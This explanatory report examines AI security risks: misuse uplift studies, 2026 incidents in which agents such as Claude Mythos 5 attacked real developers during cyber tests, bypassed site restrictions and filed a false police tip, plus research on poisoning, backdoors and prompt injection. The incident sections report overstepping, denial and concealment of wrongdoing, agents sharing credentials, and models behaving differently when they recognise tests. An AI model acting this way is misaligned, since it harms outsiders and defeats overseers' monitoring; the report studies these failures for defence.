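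Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, so attackers using a model without safeguards might gain more. The trial also measured people working with AI assistance, whereas the frameworks the NCSC describes leave much of the work to agents. The trial's models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were more than a year old by December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the length of cyber task a model could complete alone had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. At the report's rate of one doubling every eight months, that length would have more than quadrupled again by December 2026. That month the NCSC, which had called the autumn attacks unoriginal, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

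### Biological and chemical weapons

Researchers have no public record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks from which to estimate u, so they measure whether AI helps people with parts of the work. AISI uses AI models to score the feasibility of written laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, and it has checked some of the protocols in a laboratory. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would fail. AI models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

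AISI also compared people without a scientific background who used AI with a similar group who had only the internet. The AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports this as "almost five times more likely", but odds and probabilities are different. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying those by 4.7 gives the AI group a success rate of 34%, 3.4 times as high. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 82%, only 1.6 times as high.

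Performance on knowledge tests has also risen quickly. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and the best models now score roughly 61%. Their chemistry scores are catching up. These scores matter for marginal risk only if a lack of knowledge was stopping malicious people. Reporting improvement as a multiple can also make a small ability look large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang and others, found that AI greatly improved novices' accuracy on biology tasks. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17% and that nobody did any laboratory work.

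*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of 153 people with little experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that together represented the skills needed to produce a virus. Half could use the leading models of the time without their safety filters, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

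After the trial, the researchers therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which gives weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But the AI models often gave them incorrect information on one of the harder tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

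If these figures were values of u in the earlier example, the attack would rank below the fraud at 1.42 and above it at 2.62, so the best available trial can't settle even that simple comparison. The trial also gives no support for the idea that small gains multiply over a long project. Five independent steps at 1.42 each would make success 5.8 times as likely, but the same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

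An attack would also require much more than success in such a trial. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safe materials, and they did not have to obtain a dangerous agent, make it in quantity, release it or avoid the police. If those stages stop most would-be attackers, better laboratory advice adds little. On the other hand, the participants had no human help, had only eight weeks and used models that are now old. They were also novices, and someone with a biology degree might get more out of the same model by asking better questions and noticing its mistakes. The trial covered only biology, so it is weak evidence of how much AI would help someone make a chemical weapon.

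### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraud losses are easier to count than AI's contribution to them. In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Criminals had been impersonating executives by email for years, so some of that money might have been stolen without AI. In most frauds the victim never learns whether AI wrote the message, and national totals for fraud losses can't separate fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't. The 55% of O'Reilly's respondents who had encountered AI phishing were reporting attempts, many of which probably failed.

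Influence campaigns have a similar problem, because AI can produce any number of posts but can't make people read them. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older tactics, The Record reported. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know who they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention.

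These campaigns seem to have got what reach they had from the research centre and the news outlets, which operators could have used without AI. ChatGPT probably made the documents and articles cheaper to produce. AISI reports that models are becoming more persuasive, which could matter more if people increasingly ask chatbots about politics. But participants in persuasion experiments are already paying attention, so the experiments don't test whether a campaign can reach people. OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it caught, and a more careful operator could use an open-weight model that no company monitors.

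### Why experts rank misuse so high

Most of the documented cases are ordinary crime. Experts who spoke to The Straits Times thought money was the main motive for the attacks in Japan and South Korea. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, just before the rise in AI-driven attacks, and classed only 80 as nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Yet MIT's panel ranked weapons and cyberattacks joint first with dangerous capabilities, with a 21% chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

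The panel scored the worst outcomes as well as the usual ones, and a few years of ordinary crime provide very little evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack were 1% a year, there would be a 97% chance (0.99³) of three years without one. If it were 0.01% a year, that chance would be 99.97%. Three years without an attack therefore hardly help to distinguish the two risks, although one is a hundred times the other.

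Experts also expect attackers to use the tools that now find default passwords against more important targets. The NCSC warned in November that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The NCSC considers ransomware attacks using AI-powered malware highly likely by 2028. Such attacks can stop a hospital from operating, so the consequences may be severe even when the criminal only wants money.

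These are good reasons to take misuse seriously, but they don't justify a particular number. The case for a large uplift in biology rests mostly on what models know and can write, and the effect in the laboratory trial was much smaller than the protocol scores would suggest. The concern is better supported in cybersecurity, because an agent can carry out an attack through the same computer it runs on, without anyone doing laboratory work.

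### How the same abilities help defenders

A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can be as useful to the hospital as to a thief, provided the hospital fixes the flaw first. Suppose the hospital takes 30 days to install an update, which was safe when attackers needed 40 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the hospital is exposed for 25 days. To close the gap, it has to install updates within five days, however good its own AI is at finding flaws. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the company Immunefi, told The National that AI had made finding weaknesses cheap "while fixing them still runs at human speed".

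Defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent can try thousands of actions and lose little if most of them fail, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server could stop a hospital's operating theatres. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as having AI advise a person. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically and to require human approval for payments. The two positions are compatible if the automatic step is small and easy to reverse, such as disconnecting one laptop.

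Defenders have some advantages. Current attack frameworks are noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier. It recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and planting decoys, such as a fake password that no legitimate user would try, to raise the alarm and waste an attacking agent's time. Developers can also give defenders early access to a strong model, as Anthropic did by offering selected partners a preview of Claude Mythos. That head start may be short. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, Australia's cyber agency warned in 2026 that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would lag many months behind, because researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models.

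Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, predicted "quite a painful correction" for organisations that can't use AI in their defence, followed by a far better situation overall (The Independent, *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*). His prediction is plausible, because developers can use AI to search new software for flaws before releasing it, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it. Old equipment benefits less. If a hospital's scanner no longer receives updates, the hospital can't repair the flaws that AI finds, and the safest course is to keep the scanner off the internet.

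## When is the model's own behaviour a security risk?

A hospital's scheduling agent can do damage even if nobody has tampered with it and its user only wants an appointment booked. It logs in with a valid password, so the defences that keep strangers out don't stop it, and it can make hundreds of changes before anyone reads the first one. Security teams use the term "insider" for a person who does harm with access their employer gave them. The agent's similarity to an insider helps explain why practitioners rank excessive permissions for agents so high among their worries.

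Companies have long limited the risk from insiders by giving staff only the access their jobs require and recording what they do. Some questions developers ask about models would also apply to a human insider. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, considers the model's capacity for secret keeping and for "careful and decisive action". But an agent, unlike an employee, has no job to lose and can't go to prison. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so a fault in a popular model could appear in every hospital that uses it. Agents also act so quickly that rare faults can occur often. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and exceeds its authority once in every 5,000 does so twice a day.

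### Errors, overstepping and goals nobody set

If an agent cancels the wrong appointment because two patients share a name, it has made an error. If it bypasses the lock on a database to finish a booking, it has overstepped, because its user set the goal but nobody authorised the method. An agent that worked to prevent its own replacement would be pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Anthropic calls this last kind of behaviour "agentic misalignment" and gives the example of a model that protects another model, contrary to a user's instructions. In earlier experiments with invented scenarios, models resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests.

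The categories matter because they need different remedies. Clearer instructions may prevent an error, but they can't be relied on to restrain an agent that treats instructions as obstacles. In practice, the categories are hard to tell apart. In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

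In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In its reasoning, the model described the company as real but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers replayed the exercise with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The incident looks mostly like a mistake about permission, though a careful person would have checked whether the attack was allowed.

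In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In replays, however, stronger evidence that they were real made little difference to its actions until the evidence became unambiguous, which is closer to overstepping. Anthropic first described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, but withdrew that judgement in September because it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

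### The British test of July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident during a "capture the flag" exercise it gave seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In this kind of exercise, an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities.

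UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the most serious case, in which a Mythos 5 agent mistook two real software developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental matches it found while searching. The agent submitted malicious code to a public project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In a separate run, an agent left account details and instructions for other agents working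 on the same exercise, and some of them used these.

UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to finish the task properly, so the faulty instructions only partly explain their behaviour.

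### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the model. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation that could not affect anyone.

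Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared one in all 25 trials. When the researchers asked the model about the situation instead of letting it work, it needed only about four statements to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, although for some the gap depended on the question's wording.

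The researchers also tried adding a section that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 trials, which they found concerning. The drop from 25 to 3 suggests that a direct prohibition restrains this model far better than evidence about who will get hurt. A hospital that wants an agent to leave a database alone should therefore tell it so, and should also withhold permission to change the database in case the agent attacks anyway.

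When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for thinking he was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in his project, though many human programmers have one, and clocks that showed 2026, which was the correct year. All the clearly invalid reasons the team found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, and so supported carrying on. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer such mistakes, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

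Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which did, looked for the cause of similar reasoning in its own incidents and found no single one. The behaviour did not become more common over the training runs Anthropic examined, which counts somewhat against Järviniemi and colleagues' explanation.

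In Anthropic's own replays of the British incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The company said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). That is plausible for the tools that block dangerous actions as they happen, which reliably caught Anthropic's own incidents in tests. But a second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Python package incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

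### Have newer models improved?

Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises to find out whether the July attack was an isolated event. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the other runs, the main explanation in its reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
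|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly avoided attacking because an attack looked difficult, and a more capable model might overcome that difficulty. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since it usually reached its text limit before the exercise ended.

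XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports two possible explanations for why Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in the exercise. Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible, and found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The British institute's researchers can't rule out that the newer models recognised the exercise as a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, and the newer models raised it much more often.

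A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of tests, then

measured rate = (1 − r) × rate when it does not recognise a test

If a model recognised 90% of its tests and behaved harmlessly in those, a measured rate of 1% would mean a true rate of 10%. The 90% is hypothetical, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. Tests can also overstate the rate. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so it might attack less often on the real internet than its 32% suggests. But Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, so the researchers advise treating harmful conduct as evidence of a problem even when a model describes its surroundings as fake.

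### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a wider review of tests and internal work, covering much more ordinary tasks. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that most cases involved persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Mythos Preview ran commands on a university's server after an analysis tool returned an error. An unreleased model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form, but the copy didn't open or the model shut it, and the model then sent in the genuine form.

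In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" nearby, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text, not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the false tip was an error, but it would have wasted as much of a detective's time as a deliberate one.

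The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. The model sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*). The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". The British institute had caught its incident through unusual network traffic, but a completed web form looks like ordinary browsing. A hospital could therefore easily miss a similar mistake by its own agent.

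Anthropic called the real-world impact of the incidents minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work. It also moved some tests offline or ended them. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company is fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions. Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every reported case in its tests, but this is weak evidence that they would stop unfamiliar ones. An expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed (Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*).

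### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 28 September) reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends and stays within set limits. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

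This risk changed a commercial decision without an attacker or a public accident. Customers did not wait long, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, but OpenAI said that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The decision also rested on evidence that the model had deceived its testers, which is more reliable than evidence of good behaviour because models that can recognise tests may behave well only while being tested.

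### Is this just access management?

One view is that these incidents are a familiar failure to control access. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, said the British institute had "accidentally attacked other companies", which puts the responsibility on the people who ran the test. The institute now requires a reason for granting internet access and is building monitoring that can block actions during a test. Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. Limits on access work whether the agent is confused, reckless or malicious.

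The opposing view is that access management depends on knowing whom to trust. A hospital's scheduling agent needs permission to cancel appointments, and password settings can't stop it from cancelling the wrong ones. The hospital would normally test the agent before granting that permission, but if the agent recognises when it is being tested, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

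An agent's reasoning may not be a reliable guide to its actions. In tests where models continued sabotage already under way, AISI found that Mythos Preview's reasoning and actions diverged in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI doesn't know why. Models also lack the years of work history that employers can check when they can't fully trust a job interview, because developers replace models every few months.

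The incidents support limiting access first, because each one required live internet access that the agent didn't need or that someone could have restricted. They are less reassuring about agents whose work requires broad access. Before a hospital extends such an agent's permissions, it needs evidence from real use, starting with actions that staff can easily reverse.

### Long-term loss of control

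Loss of control usually means a lasting situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The Turing Institute lists it among its priority threats, and MIT's panel gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Part of that worry became more credible in 2026, when models from more than one developer attacked outsiders while carrying out ordinary assignments. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was.

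These incidents are much weaker evidence that models will seek power or resist people's control. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents, and some of the models tried to stop. In the British test, the agents did not try to break out of their isolated environment or attack the institute's systems, and staff shut them down within an hour. The developers' cyber filters were also off, so the attack rates are a poor guide to how often a hospital's agent would do anything similar.

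*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The estimate covers the models of summer 2025, not Mythos 5. After its own incidents, Anthropic said it had seen more severe examples of known faults, not a new kind of misalignment, and noted that Claude had neither hidden evidence nor coordinated with other agents.

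The British incident, which that assessment did not cover, involved both. The agents seem to have done these things to finish the exercise, which is less alarming than concealment for some purpose of their own. But concealment makes the staff's job harder whatever its purpose, because they can stop an agent only if they find out what it is doing. An agent that resisted a shutdown on a real system, or kept working towards something its task did not require, would be stronger evidence that agents could cause a lasting loss of control. The British and Anthropic investigators reported neither behaviour in these incidents.

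## Do the attacks that researchers study match those that happen?

Most research on AI security is about attackers, but incident records from 2025 and 2026 contain few of the attacks that researchers commonly study. They instead describe excessive permissions, compromised suppliers and agents that did harm without an attacker. In the summer of 2026, for example, agents broke into outside systems although nobody had attacked them. The records miss some attacks much more often than others, so it can be hard to tell whether an attack is rare or well hidden. A 2023 survey of working AI systems found that every commonly studied attack was possible against at least one of them, but that experiments often gave the attacker more access than companies do.

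### What outsiders can reach

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people between April and July 2023, all of whom worked directly with AI models or their data. Their earlier survey of 139 practitioners had asked what people feared. This time they asked each person to pick one project and say whether outsiders could access its training data, weights, inputs and outputs. They then compared the answers with the access that six well-known attacks need. The study predates the widespread use of agents and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

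In 32.8% of the projects, outsiders could query the model and see its outputs but had no access to the training data or weights. In 25.1%, they had access to none of these. Another 25.1% of respondents skipped at least one of the four questions. Among the 203 people who answered all four, 44% had projects where outsiders could only query the model and see its outputs, and about a third had projects where outsiders had no access.

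| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Adversarial example, white-box | Weights and inputs | 4.1% |
| Adversarial example, black-box | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference (learning general facts about the training data) | Weights | 4.8% |

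These are shares of projects where someone could attempt the attack, and many attempts would fail. Membership inference, for example, works poorly against a model trained on each record only once. The figures for poisoning and backdoors are also uncertain because the questionnaire asked whether outsiders could access the training data, and someone who can read data can't necessarily change it.

But a poisoner may not need access to a company's own files. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources, where an attacker could plant poison. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, so an attacker could also tamper with a model before the company downloaded it. For example, a hospital may keep its X-rays private but still depend on a model whose training data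 it has never examined.

Practitioners who knew more about AI security didn't give outsiders any less access. Grosse and colleagues suggest that access may depend instead on the business model or the application. A company that sells predictions, for example, has to let customers query its model.

### How much the experiments assumed

Many experiments assumed that attackers could alter a large share of the training data. Grosse and colleagues used an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers. The attacks in 13 of them altered 10–30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. The attacks in 20 of 32 backdoor papers also altered 10–30%. But fewer than 10.7% of the practitioners got that share of their data from public sources. Most of the others used no public data, a little or a great deal.

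There was a similar mismatch in the number of queries. The table compares the number that practitioners allowed over a model's lifetime with the number that published attacks needed.

| Queries | Practitioners allowing this many | Black-box adversarial example papers | Model extraction papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
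| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% of practitioners didn't answer. An attack that needs more than 100,000 queries could reach at most 16.7% of these models, while one that needs a few dozen could reach up to 44.4%. Grosse and colleagues therefore want researchers to study attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, and attacks by people who can see a model's outputs but can't choose its inputs.

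Events since 2023 have weakened both criticisms for large language models. The 250-document experiments needed to poison a far smaller share of the training data than earlier poisoning researchers had assumed. The 2026 campaigns against Claude used far more queries than the extraction papers had budgeted, and their operators used fake accounts to get around access rules.

Agents have also given outsiders new ways to reach a model. In the survey, 25.1% of projects were closed to outsiders, but they would no longer be closed if their owners connected the models to an inbox. If a hospital's agent reads referral letters, for example, anyone who can send one can supply input to the agent without a login. A repeat of the survey today might therefore find more exposed systems, though nobody has published one.

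### Two earlier critiques

Practitioners had doubted the research for some time. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). One security analyst said the main worries were targeted phishing and malware, and attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Only five organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

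The team also read out a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack.) The interviewees were choosing the most damaging attack, not necessarily the most likely. The team thought poisoning may have ranked high because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious in 2016 when users taught it to post offensive messages.

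In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found no real incident that involved either adversarial examples or gradients, the calculations that researchers use to choose the changes in an adversarial example.

They then examined data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022, the detector couldn't confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found tricks that had been known for decades. This is good evidence that simple methods still work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are absent, because the experts would never have seen a phishing page that the detector confidently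 classified as harmless.

The structure of real systems also makes some attacks harder. Facebook's spam detection, another of the team's cases, had several layers, and the first ones were meant to block anyone sending many queries. Its verdicts were delayed, so an attacker couldn't easily learn which change had worked. For attacks on image classifiers, researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that these attacks worked less well on real classifiers that companies offer over the internet, and that common mistakes in the earlier experiments partly explained the difference.

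Apruzzese and colleagues also criticised how researchers measure the resources an attack needs. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. A criminal with little time might prefer the third-place team's approach, even though a researcher who counted only queries would rate it worse.

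When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little to the evidence.

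### What the incident records contain

Kumar and colleagues had asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on one that security staff already used for ordinary attacks. MITRE's ATLAS is now such a catalogue. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, a training organisation, gives a later count of 170 techniques and 57 case studies. MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means only that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and higher grades require more evidence than that. In May 2026 MITRE (2026) announced a filter that lets defenders sort techniques by grade. The filter helps a hospital separate laboratory results from established threats, but the catalogue can't show how often attackers use each technique.

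Incident collections come closer to measuring frequency, although their definitions of an incident vary widely. One public index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries. The AI Incident Database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) removed duplicates and kept only incidents linked to 47 AI vendors, which left 320.

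*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) provides the clearest comparison between research and practice. It catalogues 199 incidents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026 that involved agents. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, 72 caused real harm, and the other 38 came from developers' own tests and threat reports. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations but only two of the 72 harmful incidents. Sixty-two of the harmful incidents involved no attacker.

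Among incidents with an attacker, prompt injection made up 86% of the demonstrations and two of the ten cases of real harm. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere between about 3% and 56% if they were a random sample, which is still well below 86%. But they aren't a random sample, because a programmer whose agent deletes a database may complain online, while a company that has lost customer data to an attacker has reasons to keep quiet.

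Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Wider use of agents probably explains some of the increase, and developers may also be reporting more of their own failures. The growth still supports practitioners' concern about agents with too many permissions.

Several records include incidents involving supply chains. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 28 of the 199 incidents (14%) involved the connectors, skills and extensions that give agents their tools. IBM's 2025 survey of data breaches attributed 30% of AI security incidents to supply chain compromises, including apps and plug-ins, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. The two figures measure different things, because an extension can be where something went wrong even if nobody tampered with it.

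Misconfiguration is harder to quantify. OWASP's quarterly round-ups cover only selected incidents. The one for early 2026 attributes many of the risks to misconfigurations, excessive permissions and design flaws, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. In one case, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help break into Mexican government agencies and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. In another, compromised versions of the software tool LiteLLM led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, and Meta paused its work with the firm. In the third, researchers found that excessive default permissions could let an agent in Google's cloud extract credentials. None of the three depended on poisoned training data or an adversarial example.

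Percentages calculated from these round-ups would be unreliable because OWASP selects the cases and doesn't claim to cover everything. OWASP (2025) also said its list for the second quarter of that year included research findings as well as real exploits.

IBM's 2026 survey suggests that attacks on AI systems are fairly common among companies that suffer breaches. According to the law firm Baker Donelson, 21% of all breaches involved an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, but this figure alone can't show that poor controls contributed, because companies without such breaches may lack them too. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* adds that many of the incidents came from connected software, cloud settings and poor oversight, and not from flaws in the model alone.

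One of IBM's findings supports the researchers. Model inversion attacks, which researchers have studied for years, were the most expensive AI incidents, at an average of $6.07 million. In these attacks, someone uses a model to reconstruct or infer its training data. Prompt injection came next at $5.89 million. But the start-up interviews showed that practitioners often confuse attacks on models with ordinary security problems, so some respondents may have used "model inversion" for any leak through an AI system.

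### Why few incidents need not mean low risk

Some attacks never reach a public record because nobody notices that something is wrong. In other cases, someone notices a problem but doesn't recognise an attack as the cause, or recognises the attack but doesn't report it in a form that a database accepts.

Software flaws often receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public register that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used a classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or about 300 at most, had a CVE identifier. Most of these discussions probably didn't describe attacks, and several may concern the same flaw. Even so, anyone who relied on the register alone would miss many security problems. The register also doesn't cover mistakes such as a hospital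 giving its AI agent too many permissions, because the product itself has no flaw.

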